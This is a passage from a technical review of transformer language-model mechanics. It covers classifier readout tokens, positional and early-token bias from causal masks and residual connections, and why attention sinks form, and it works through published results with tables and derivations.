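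Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, tried this readout and three others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a causal language model, on two sets of patents. The table gives the average F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds all the correct labels and adds no wrong ones.

| Readout | Five classes, one per patent | 14 labels, several per patent possible |
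|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.864 | 0.851 |
| Largest value of each vector entry | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Trainable CLS token at the start | 0.301 | 0.000 |

Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest that a new token cannot accumulate enough signal in the available training time. But the causal mask alone would explain both low scores, by making the classifier give the same output for every patent. On the first dataset, a classifier that always predicts the same class is right only for the patents in that class. On the second, the classifier assigns a label only if the label's probability exceeds 0.5, and a constant probability settles near the label's overall frequency. If no label applies to more than half of the patents, the classifier never assigns any, and the F1 score is zero.

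The gap of about 0.01 between the last token and the mean is too small to matter much, especially since the same last-token setup scored only 0.785 on the second dataset in the paper's main comparison.

A first token can carry information about the input if the attention mask doesn't block it from attending to later tokens. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) removed the causal restriction for the BOS token in a single layer while the model read the prompt. Without retraining, the average accuracy of four vision-language models rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over step-by-step prompting, a gain comparable to the standard deviations in the results.

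### Which parts of attention the readout trains

In a one-layer classifier that has no residual connection and reads its answer from position $r$, only the query at $r$ affects the output. Gradient descent therefore trains the query map only on the token at $r$, but it trains the key and value maps on every token.

The derivative of the output with respect to one token's embedding $x_k$ shows this division. Let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the query, key and value maps and $u$ the output layer, so that $g_k=u\cdot v_k$. Then

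$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial x_k}=\underbrace{\alpha_k W_V^{\top}u}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{\frac{\alpha_k(g_k-T)}{\sqrt d}\,W_K^{\top}q_r}_{\text{key}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_j\alpha_j(g_j-T)\,W_Q^{\top}k_j}_{\text{query, only if }k=r}.$$

The first two terms are proportional to the attention the readout token receives, as are the value updates that Agarwal and colleagues describe. The third term depends on more than the readout token's own weight, because it sums contributions from every token the query can attend to.

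In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) prove a version of this for a model that predicts one of many tokens from the last position. Their Theorem 3 covers the part of the gradient that comes from the correct labels, averaged over the training data. The value part moves a token's embedding according to the labels that occur with that token, with each occurrence weighted by its attention. The query part is proportional to how often the token comes last in an input, so in this one-layer model a token that never comes last gets no training as a query.

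One experiment shows how attention controls the speed of learning. Each input contained one relevant number from 11 to 20 among irrelevant numbers from 21 to 60, and the label was whether the relevant number was odd or even. Attention was roughly uniform at first, then fell to nearly zero on the irrelevant numbers. After that, the irrelevant numbers' embeddings barely changed, while those of the relevant numbers kept growing and split into an odd group and an even group.

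With a CLS token as the readout, $x_r$ is the same in every input, so a single attention layer always uses the same query and therefore could not solve the even pairs task. Deeper models are less restricted because the CLS token's vector, and therefore its query, depends on the input after the first layer. The queries at other positions also receive gradients in every layer except the top one, because those positions' outputs are used to compute the next layer's keys and values. Mean pooling also trains all the queries in the top layer, with each query's gradient scaled by $1/n$ for an input of $n$ tokens.

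A residual connection creates another difference, because it carries the readout token's own vector straight to the output. With a CLS token in a one-layer model, this only adds a constant. With the last token of a text, it adds that token's content, which helps in the even pairs task but helps less if every text ends in a full stop.

Some systems therefore append an end-of-sequence token and read the answer from it. This gives them a fixed query with access to the whole input, but the token may still need training. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) found that, without fine-tuning, reading from the end-of-sequence token was consistently worse for clustering texts than reading from the text's own last token.

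### CLS, last token or mean?

Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) varied both the mask and the readout in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*. They fine-tuned two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases. Their first-token readout uses one token per class.

| Mask during fine-tuning | Readout | 2B average | 9B average |
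|---|---|---|---|
| None | First tokens | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| None | Mean | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| None | Last token | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| Causal | Mean | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Causal | Last token | 88.6 | 90.4 |

Without the causal mask, it hardly matters which tokens the classifier reads its answer from, and the best choice differs between the two models. The first tokens work nearly as well as the last, even though Gemma learned language under a causal mask, which prevented its first token from using information from later tokens.

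With the causal mask, the last token is clearly better than the mean, but most of the gap comes from one task. RTE is the task of deciding whether one text implies another, and it has only 2,490 training examples. The 2B model scored 61.0 on it with the mean and 86.6 with the last token. Without RTE, the average gap falls from 4.1 points to 1.4. The mask prevents tokens in the first text from attending to the second, so their vectors contain nothing about how the two are related, but the mean still includes them. On the pair tasks with more than 100,000 training examples, the gap was below one point, so fine-tuning can apparently compensate when there is enough data.

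The best readout also varies among text embedding models, which search systems use to compare texts:

- Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, used a model without a causal mask. Mean pooling scored 53.6 averaged over types of task, against 52.6 to 53.1 for the alternatives.
- *M3DR* (2025) adapted the decoder model Gemma 3 to search for images of documents. Reading from the last token gave a ranking score of 49.3 out of 100, and mean pooling only 35.9.
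- *Text2Token* (2025) reports that its own training method works better with the last token, while an earlier method, LLM2Vec, works better with the mean.

The last comparison suggests that part of a readout's quality comes from training the model to use it. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) gives the same explanation for a weak CLS token. It used LayoutLM, an encoder trained to fill in masked words but not on any objective for whole documents. Grouping documents by the mean vector matched their true categories with a score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.55 for the CLS vector.

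For simple properties of a text, how a classifier reads the tokens may make almost no difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used linear classifiers to detect sentiment from the internal vectors of three language models. Classifiers that averaged the vectors scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher than those that read only the last token, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

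Text length matters more. Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *LMK > CLS*, fine-tuned the encoder ModernBERT for search on passages of up to 512 tokens. CLS scored slightly higher than the mean on benchmarks with short texts (45.2 against 44.3) but much lower on those with long texts (37.2 against 44.9). With a multilingual encoder and different training data, however, CLS did better than the mean on one set of long documents (24.9 against 17.0).

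Their own method places separator tokens at intervals throughout the text and averages only their vectors. On LongEmbed, a benchmark of long texts, it scored 70.6 with the multilingual encoder after training on 512-token texts, against 46.1 for CLS. Training on texts of up to 8,192 tokens raised the CLS score to 56.2. The longer training texts helped CLS most on a test set that resembled the training documents, where they nearly closed the gap between the two methods.

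### What happens when text moves through a document

Doshi and colleagues also found that in documents of more than 8,192 tokens, the CLS token's attention in the final layer went mostly to the early part of the text. Training on longer texts weakened this bias but didn't remove it. They attribute the bias to the rotary encoding, which tends to lower attention scores over long distances. CLS stands at the start, so the tokens nearest to it are the early ones.

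A model that reads from the last token can still favour the start of its input, so distance from the readout isn't the whole explanation. In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) took 1,130 search queries with a known relevant passage, moved that passage to ten evenly spaced positions in its document, and measured how well a search system found the document. Retrieval was better than with the original document when the passage came first, and worse at every other position. The pattern held for RepLLaMA, a causal model that reads from an end-of-sequence token. A causal mask can favour early tokens, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of training.

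Their other model is better suited to that question because its encoder has no causal mask and they tested it at several stages of training. They cut each of 24,000 documents into ten equal parts and compared the embedding of each part with that of the whole document. After the model had learned only to fill in missing words, all ten parts were about equally similar to the whole. The next stage, contrastive training, taught the model to give two random excerpts from the same document similar embeddings. After this stage, similarity to the whole fell from the first part to the last, whether the embedding came from the decoder or from averaging. The readout can't explain this preference for early parts, since averaging treats all positions alike.

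Coelho and colleagues suspect that the preference for the start of a document comes from web pages, which often put the main points first. In the search data used for the final training stage, half of the relevant passages started within the first 746 characters of the document, and further training on this data strengthened the preference. The excerpts used in contrastive training may also contribute, since each covered 10% to 50% of an input of at most 2,048 tokens, so this training never used more than about 1,024 positions.

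*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* measured the effect by inserting irrelevant text into documents. The table shows how similar the new embedding was to the original when the inserted text was a fifth as long as the document. It also shows results from estimating how much each sentence contributed to the embedding in documents with shuffled sentences.

| Positional encoding | Similarity, insertion at the start | Similarity, insertion at the end | Correlation of contribution with position, shuffled |
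|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.885 | 0.963 | −0.13 |
| Rotary | 0.819 | 0.968 | −0.12 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 | −0.08 |

Removing text had a similar effect. The median similarity was 10.6% lower after removing the first half of the sentences than after removing the last half.

Because the preference remains after shuffling, the paper attributes it to the models and not to the structure of documents. Shuffling shows that the trained models favour early positions whatever they contain. But the models were trained on ordinary documents, so they could have learned the preference from how people write. The correlations are also weak, with position accounting for less than 2% of the variation in how much sentences contribute.

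### Does a large weight on a special token mean that the classifier uses it?

A classifier that reads from a CLS token is built to use that token's vector, however much attention other tokens give it. In the top layer, only the CLS token's own attention weights affect the answer. The other tokens' weights, including those they give to CLS, change only their own vectors, which the classifier doesn't read.

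*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) provides the best-known early evidence on special tokens. It examined BERT, the encoder that made the CLS convention standard. BERT also marks the end of each text segment with a separator token. In the early layers, some heads attended heavily to CLS. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been split evenly across tokens.

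Clark and colleagues tested whether the separators mattered by calculating how much the loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 upwards, attention to separators was high, but changing it slightly would have very little effect on the loss. They proposed that a head attends to a separator when the pattern it normally responds to is absent, so that the attention has little effect.

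That is good evidence against reading these weights as a measure of importance, but the calculation concerns only small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen without the separators. It also used BERT's original task, predicting masked words. Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier trains the CLS token for a new purpose and can change what the other special tokens contribute, so the test would have to be repeated on the fine-tuned classifier.

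## How much do positions differ before any training?

Before training, a causal language model has random parameters and nearly even attention weights. Its output still responds much more strongly to some input positions than to others because of the causal mask and the residual connections.

The weights are nearly even because the starting queries and keys are small and random, so all attention scores are close to zero. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Transformers Are Born Biased* when they replace attention in an untrained model with a plain average. Their untrained models did predict certain tokens more often than others. Given random inputs, one small model predicted its most frequent token 58.5 times as often as expected by chance, but a different random seed led to a different most frequent token. The bias towards certain positions depends much less on the seed, since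 every seed has the same mask.

### Four tokens by hand

Take the earlier example of equal attention weights under a causal mask, but with four tokens instead of three. In the second layer, the last token averages four vectors that are already mixtures. The first is all token 1, the second is half token 1, the third is a third token 1 and the fourth is a quarter token 1. Token 1 therefore has a share of

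$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.52 .$$

Token 2 is missing from the first mixture, so its share is ¼(½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.27. Token 3 has a share of 0.15, and token 4, which occurs only in the last mixture, has 0.06.

A residual connection carries each layer's input forward to its output. If the output is half input and half attention average, a quarter of the last token's final vector has bypassed attention in both layers and comes entirely from token 4. Half has gone through attention once and is an even mixture of all four tokens. The remaining quarter has gone through attention twice and has the shares above. In total, tokens 1 to 4 contribute 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, which is a U-shape.

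The shape changes as the model gets deeper:

| Layers | Kept by the residual connection | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | nothing | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | half | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 4 | nothing | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 4 | half | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 8 | nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| 8 | half | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

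At eight layers, the rise at the end disappears even with the residual connection. Keeping half of the input in every layer delays the shift towards token 1 but doesn't prevent it.

### Why depth favours the first token

Wu and colleagues proved that this shift doesn't require equal weights. They treat the mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that may attend to it, including itself, so only token 1 can reach all the others. A route of two arrows carries content through two layers. They compute one token's influence on another by multiplying the attention weights along each route between them and adding up the products. In two layers, four routes lead to token 4 from token 1, three from token 2, two from token 3 and one from token 4 itself.

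Their Theorem 4.1 covers attention without residual connections. It assumes that the query and key maps stay within a fixed size and that the value maps don't make the vectors grow without limit as layers accumulate. The attention scores are then bounded too. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every permitted weight is at least some positive number $\varepsilon$. After $t+1$ layers, the influence of token $j$ on any later token is at most

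$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}\qquad(j>1),$$

with a constant $C$ below 1. To see why, take all the tokens from position $j$ onwards as a group. Each gives at least $\varepsilon$ to each of the $j-1$ tokens before the group, so every layer moves at least a fraction $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of the group's influence to earlier positions. None of it can return, because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. In the limit, token 1 has all the influence.

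The theorem gives the direction of the shift but only a weak bound on its speed. For 4,096 tokens and scores between −5 and 5, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00000001, and even for the last token the bound takes roughly 15,000 layers to fall by half. With equal weights, as in the table, the shift takes only a few layers.

Wu and colleagues also consider two other masks. Under a sliding-window mask, each token attends only to itself and a fixed number of its predecessors, so content from token 1 needs several layers to reach distant tokens. With 1,025 tokens and a window of 257, it needs four layers to reach the last token. Influence still converges on token 1, but more slowly when the window is narrower. Under a prefix mask, the first $K$ tokens attend to one another, and all later tokens attend to them. Influence then converges on those $K$ tokens together, and each keeps a share.

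Wu and colleagues link these results to attention sinks, which tend to appear on the same tokens. But a sink is a large attention weight in a single layer, whereas influence can build up on token 1 across layers even when the attention weights in every layer are uniform.

### Distance-based encodings pull the other way

ALiBi's penalty of $m$ per token of distance favours recent tokens in every layer. Theorem 4.5 of Wu and colleagues combines this with the causal mask. After $t+1$ layers, the influence of a token $x$ positions back is, up to constant factors,

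$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}.$$

The binomial coefficient, which counts the routes, grows with distance, while the exponential shrinks. Their product peaks at about $x=t/(e^{m}-1)$. With $m=0.5$, a single layer gives the most influence to the token itself, but 24 layers give the most to a token about 35 positions back. With $m=0.1$, the peak moves to 219 positions back, and in a shorter input the first token would have the most influence. The formula gives the exact shape if all tokens have equal scores apart from the penalty and the start of the text is far away. Otherwise, the hidden constants can grow with depth, so the peak is only a rough guide.

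Wu and colleagues derive a similar competition for rotary encoding, but they assume that each query points in nearly the same direction as the keys before the rotation. The decay is also very weak. With only the slowest rotation, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the decay factor is around 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens.

Chowdhury points out that random queries and keys are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating them doesn't change their average dot product. When he removed the rotary encoding from an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, the ranking of positions by influence stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Rotary encoding can therefore favour recent tokens only once training has given the queries and keys some common direction. He concludes that efforts to flatten positional encodings are misdirected, and includes ALiBi among them. But his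 argument doesn't cover ALiBi, because its penalty is the same for random vectors as for trained ones.

### The exact profile at initialisation

Chowdhury extends the four-token calculation to long inputs. In his model, all attention weights are equal, and a fraction $\alpha$ of each layer's output comes from attention and $1-\alpha$ from the residual connection. He leaves out the feed-forward networks, the normalisation, and an input's effect on the attention weights, which is negligible in a wide untrained model.

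Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the input length. Without residual connections, the influence after $H$ layers has the density

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}.$$

One layer gives a flat line. Two layers give $\ln(1/x)$, which rises without limit towards the start. With residual connections, the last token has an extra share of $(1-\alpha)^H$ from bypassing attention in every layer, and the density elsewhere is

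$$\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1},$$

where $r$ is the number of layers in which a route uses attention.

The table works this out for 24 layers, 2,048 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$. An even split would give each token 0.049%.

| Token | Share of the influence | Compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4% | 49 times |
| 1,024th | 0.023% | 0.46 times |
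| Second to last | 0.010% | 0.21 times |
| Last | 8.0% | 164 times |

The profile is U-shaped only in a narrow sense. Influence falls from the first token to the second-to-last, then jumps at the last. The low point is next to the end, not in the middle, and only the last token benefits from recency. Herasimchyk and colleagues make the same observation about Chowdhury's model. Language models do better with documents near the end of their input, but this advantage covers far more than one token, so the initial profile can't explain it alone. Chowdhury found that in the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, the peak had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the input.

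His abstract also describes the middle as a "factorial dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$. For 24 layers that would be about $4\times10^{-23}$, but this figure comes from the formula without residual connections. With them, the routes that use attention exactly once contribute $H\alpha(1-\alpha)^{H-1}$ to the density at every position, which is 0.21 in the example. Middle tokens in an untrained model therefore have a small influence, but it is well above zero.

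Chowdhury's measurements support the residual formula. He computed how strongly each input embedding affects the sum of all the model's output scores. In untrained Qwen2-0.5B, the highest value was about 100 times the lowest. The rank correlation between theory and measurement was 0.99, though almost any curve that falls until the second-to-last token would score nearly as high. The Wasserstein distance, a stricter comparison, was only 0.02. It measures how far influence would have to move along the input to turn one curve into the other. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use absolute positional encodings, also had a U-shaped profile.

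### Collapse depends on the total amount of mixing

Chowdhury presents residual connections as the reason why real models don't give all their influence to the first token, as Theorem 4.1 predicts. The four-token table shows that this can't be the whole explanation, since the last token's share vanishes with depth there too. Herasimchyk and colleagues found the missing condition by letting the mixing vary from layer to layer:

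$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)} .$$

Here $A^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $t$, $I$ passes each token on unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the fraction that comes from attention. By Theorem 5.5, under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, the outcome depends on the sum of all the $\lambda_t$. If the sum is infinite, the first token ends up with all the influence. If it is finite, every token keeps a positive share of its own final vector, however many layers follow.

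In the four-token example, each layer multiplies the last token's share of itself by $1-\tfrac34\lambda_t$. If $\lambda_t$ is always ½, the share is 0.39 after two layers and 0.02 after eight, and it tends to zero. If $\lambda_t$ is ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, these values sum to 1 and the share settles at about 0.42. With a constant $\alpha$, as in Chowdhury's model, the share therefore tends to zero as it would without a residual connection, but more slowly.

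Real models have a finite number of layers, so neither limit applies to them directly. For finite depth, Herasimchyk and colleagues assume that a later token never gives a larger share of its attention to any opening stretch of the text than an earlier token does. Equal weights satisfy this assumption. For example, token 2 gives half its attention to token 1, and token 4 gives a quarter. They prove that, under this assumption, each additional layer moves influence towards the start, while a stronger residual connection or an encoding that favours recent tokens moves it towards the end.

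These three forces often produce a U-shape, but not always. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the third of three tokens gives 98% of its attention to the second, and the second gives 99% to itself. With a total mixing of 2, spread over many small steps, the tokens' shares of influence are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the middle token dominates. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach the same conclusion for a model with continuous depth. The mask can amplify the influence of early tokens and the residual connection can preserve that of the last, but neither forces a U-shape by itself. Chowdhury calls the U-shape a "structural inevitability" of deep models, but his proof establishes this only for equal attention weights, which untrained models roughly have and trained models don't.

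Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their theory on ten pretrained models and three collections of text. They estimated each $\lambda_t$ from the lengths of the residual and attention vectors and used it to predict the influence profile. The average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and measured profiles, as a fraction of the input length, was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with $\lambda_t=\tfrac12$ in every layer, and 0.09 with the estimated values. In models with 28 to 80 layers, predictions that use a constant half are nearly as inaccurate as those that omit the residual connection.

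Chowdhury objects that the mixing fractions come from trained models, so a good fit can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of training. The objection is fair, and it is stronger for the models with rotary encoding, because their predictions also use the trained attention weights and values, averaged over many texts. The predictions for the ALiBi models use only the mask, the fixed distance penalties and the mixing fractions. The distances between these predictions and the measured profiles were between 0.02 and 0.19 across the three collections of text.

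Herasimchyk and colleagues found more direct evidence that mixing matters by multiplying the attention output in every layer of six trained models by 0.8 or 1.2. They predicted how this would shift influence at the start and end of the input. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The shifts were generally smaller than predicted, probably because the scaling also altered the attention weights in later layers.

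### What normalisation does to the scores

None of the three theories accounts for layer normalisation separately. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2025) finds that layer normalisation favours recent tokens in models with a causal mask and no positional encoding. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, but Herasimchyk and colleagues say the result concerns attention scores in the second layer, not influence across the whole model.

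A simple calculation shows how a preference for nearby positions can arise before training. Suppose the input vectors are random, equally long and nearly orthogonal. After one layer of equal attention without a residual connection, the vector at position $i$ is the average of the first $i$ inputs. Its dot product with the vector at an earlier position $j$ is proportional to $1/i$, so it is the same for every earlier position. But the average of random vectors gets shorter as more of them are included. Once the vectors are normalised to equal length, their similarity is $\sqrt{j/i}$, which is higher for closer positions. For the fourth token, the similarities to positions 1 to 4 are 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 and 1.

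If the query and key maps preserve this similarity, recent tokens get higher scores. Independent random maps don't preserve it on average, so a model would probably have to learn to use it. The calculation also fits Zuo and colleagues' measurements in untrained models, where nearby tokens had more similar vectors after one causal layer.

### From influence to gradients

Chowdhury argues that training can't easily replace the initial profile, because error signals travel back along the same routes that carry content forward. A token with little influence on the final vector also receives little of the error signal from it. He describes this as each position having a learning rate proportional to its influence.

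That is a reasonable description for a classifier that reads its answer from the last token. A language model, however, makes a prediction at every position during training, and a token in the middle of one prediction's context is the last token for another. The table adds up the shares from the example with two layers that each keep half their input:

| Prediction made at | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
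|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Total | 2.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The profile for the last prediction is U-shaped, but the total over all predictions falls steadily from the first token to the last. So if the errors at all positions are about equally large, next-token training favours early positions and doesn't neglect the middle in particular.

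Most positions also have no parameters of their own. The model uses the same query, key and value maps at every position, so an update from a token near the start also changes how it treats tokens in the middle. GPT-2 is a partial exception because it learns a separate vector for each position. A position's influence affects only the size of a gradient, but training raises or lowers an attention score according to whether the token helps more than the current average, which depends on the data.

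*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) reviews a result that makes a similar distinction for graph neural networks. The upper limit on how sensitive one node can be to another depends on both the number of routes between them and the learned functions, but the actual sensitivity can be far below that limit.

Chowdhury trained Qwen2-0.5B from random weights for 100 steps, using text from 50 examples. The influence of the middle tokens fell further relative to that of the last token. In the fully pretrained model, the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with about 100 times before training, so training widened the gap. Chowdhury concludes that training fails to overcome the initial profile, but the experiment can't show whether the gap widened because of the starting point or because of the text. Huan and Yuan derive an equation for how influence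 shifts during training. A position gains relative influence when its sensitivity shrinks more slowly than the average, so the outcome depends on the data and the current weights as well as on the mask.

### Small networks trained with and without a bias in the data

Wu and colleagues separated the two causes by controlling where the useful information was. They trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight item-label pairs followed by a query item. The network had to give the label of the item in the same class as the query. To test for a positional preference, they put the same item at two positions and compared accuracy when the correct label was at the earlier position with accuracy when it was at the later one.

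When the matching item was equally likely to appear at any position in the training inputs, the networks were still biased towards earlier positions. Adding layers strengthened this bias with every positional encoding, and ALiBi weakened it more than rotary encoding did. Training on balanced data therefore doesn't remove the bias that comes from the causal mask.

Unbalanced training data could override the bias toward the beginning if the network had a positional encoding. Networks with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned to favour the first, middle or last position, depending on where the matching item was in training. Networks with only a causal mask favoured the beginning in every case. A U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only when the network had a positional encoding and the matching item was always first or last in training.

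## Why do language models put so much attention on the first token?

Attention weights in an untrained language model are nearly even, so the large weight on the first token must come from training. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in a model with 60 million parameters. A token that gets a large weight from most queries, whatever its content, is called an attention sink. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on a string of random tokens, so the meaning of the first token can't be the reason.

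Researchers have proposed two main uses for the sink. It may give heads a harmless place to put excess attention, or it may stop the token vectors in a deep model from blending together.

### Heads that have nothing to add

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. Even if no earlier token is relevant, the head still averages the tokens' value vectors, and the residual connection adds the result to the current token's vector. But if one token has a value vector close to zero, the head can put most of its weight there and leave the current token's vector almost unchanged. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a widely discussed explanation in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. Clark and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for BERT's separator tokens. The first token is especially convenient under a causal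 mask because it is the only token that every query can attend to.

Some heads in real models seem to switch on and off this way. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the BOS token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token has the shortest. Another head, in Llama-2-7B, spreads its attention in varied patterns over computer code but puts nearly all of it on the first token when the input is a Wikipedia article.

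Gradient descent can find such a target without any special encouragement. Suppose the best output for a head is zero, and its error is $\tfrac12|y|^2$, where $y=\sum_j\alpha_jv_j$ is the actual output. The derivative of the error with respect to the attention score of token $k$ is

$$\alpha_k\,y\cdot(v_k-y),$$

which has the same form as the derivative for a classifier. If the first token has a value of zero, its derivative is $-\alpha_1|y|^2$. This is negative for as long as the head outputs anything at all, so each training step raises the first token's score.

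### A task that forces a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) constructed a task that no one-layer softmax model can solve accurately without an attention sink.

Each sequence begins with a BOS token and contains one trigger token at a random position, and the other tokens are ordinary. Three entries of each token's vector mark whether the token is BOS, trigger or ordinary. The remaining entries are random, except in the BOS token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the BOS token. Everywhere else it must output zero. For the sequence BOS, $p$, $q$, $t$, $r$, with $t$ as the trigger, the correct outputs are $0$, $0$, $0$, $(p+q+t)/3$ and $0$.

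Theorem 1 says that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta$ with the following property. If the worst error of a one-layer softmax model is at most $\eta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weight on the BOS token satisfies

$$\alpha_{i,1}\ge1-\varepsilon$$

at every position $i$ other than the trigger's. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

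1. Suppose ordinary tokens keep a noticeable share of the attention at positions where the output should be zero. By looking at short sequences, where nothing else can cancel their contribution, Ran-Milo shows that the value map must send many of these tokens almost to zero.
2. The content is random and continuous, so two of these tokens, $z$ and $z'$, differ substantially in one content entry and agree in all the others.
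3. Compare the sequences BOS, $z$, $t$ and BOS, $z'$, $t$. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by $\tfrac12(z-z')$. But the value map has erased $z$ and $z'$, so the model's two outputs can differ only along the direction of the trigger's own value. There are at least two content entries, so one can choose an entry where that direction can't supply the difference, and at least one output must be wrong.

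The value map must therefore preserve content for when the trigger appears, so the rest of the time the model must attend to a token that carries no content. If 15 other tokens have equal scores, the BOS token must score 7.3 higher than each of them to get 99% of the attention weight.

The result for deeper models is much weaker. Theorem 2 guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Both proofs cover attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward networks.

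As a control, Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens seen so far, excluding the BOS token. These weights needn't sum to 1, so a one-layer model can give all tokens zero weight at every position except the trigger and solve the task exactly with no attention on the BOS token. The theorem does extend beyond weights that sum to exactly 1. It holds for any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one.

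The results of training matched the proofs. On sequences of 16 tokens, one-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on the BOS token at every non-trigger position. ReLU models put almost none there and were about as accurate as the softmax models. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, at least one head in each layer formed a sink, but one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the BOS token.

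### Keeping token vectors apart

Barbero and colleagues start from a different problem, which they call over-mixing. Each attention layer averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. In a deep model or a long input, the vectors of different tokens could become so similar that later layers can't distinguish them.

They measure mixing by the influence of token $i$ on the final vector of token $j$, expressed as a derivative. Their Theorem 3.2 gives an upper limit:

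$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{\text{routes } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)} .$$

The sum runs over all routes from $i$ to $j$ through the $L$ layers. Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention weights of all the heads for one step, plus a term for the residual connection if the step stays on the same token. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. A sink weakens the routes between the other tokens. If every head gives 80% of its weight to the first token and divides the rest in the old proportions, each step between two other tokens keeps a fifth of its weight, and a route with three such steps keeps 1/125.

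This fits Herasimchyk and colleagues' result that the total amount of mixing determines how much of its own vector a token keeps. When a head attends mostly to a token with a very short value vector, its output is also very short, so the large weight on the first token reduces mixing rather than spreading that token's content.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the change through the layers. The change stayed fairly contained when the prompt included the BOS token, but when the token was removed, attention became much smoother and the change spread far more widely. In prompts that asked the model to add numbers, removing the BOS token also left the tokens' final vectors closer to their average, and this effect grew as the prompts got longer.

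However, removing a token that a trained model depends on can break the model, so the vectors might blend for that reason and not because every model without a sink would over-mix. Barbero and colleagues' training runs show how large this dependence can be. They trained models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and varied how they packed documents into the 2,048-token window. Under the document mask, a token can't attend to other documents in the same window, but a BOS token fixed at the start of the window remains visible to every token.

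| Mask and use of BOS in training | Test input | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, no BOS | Text | 65% | 2.70 |
| Causal, BOS always first | BOS + text | 91% | 2.69 |
| Causal, BOS always first | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
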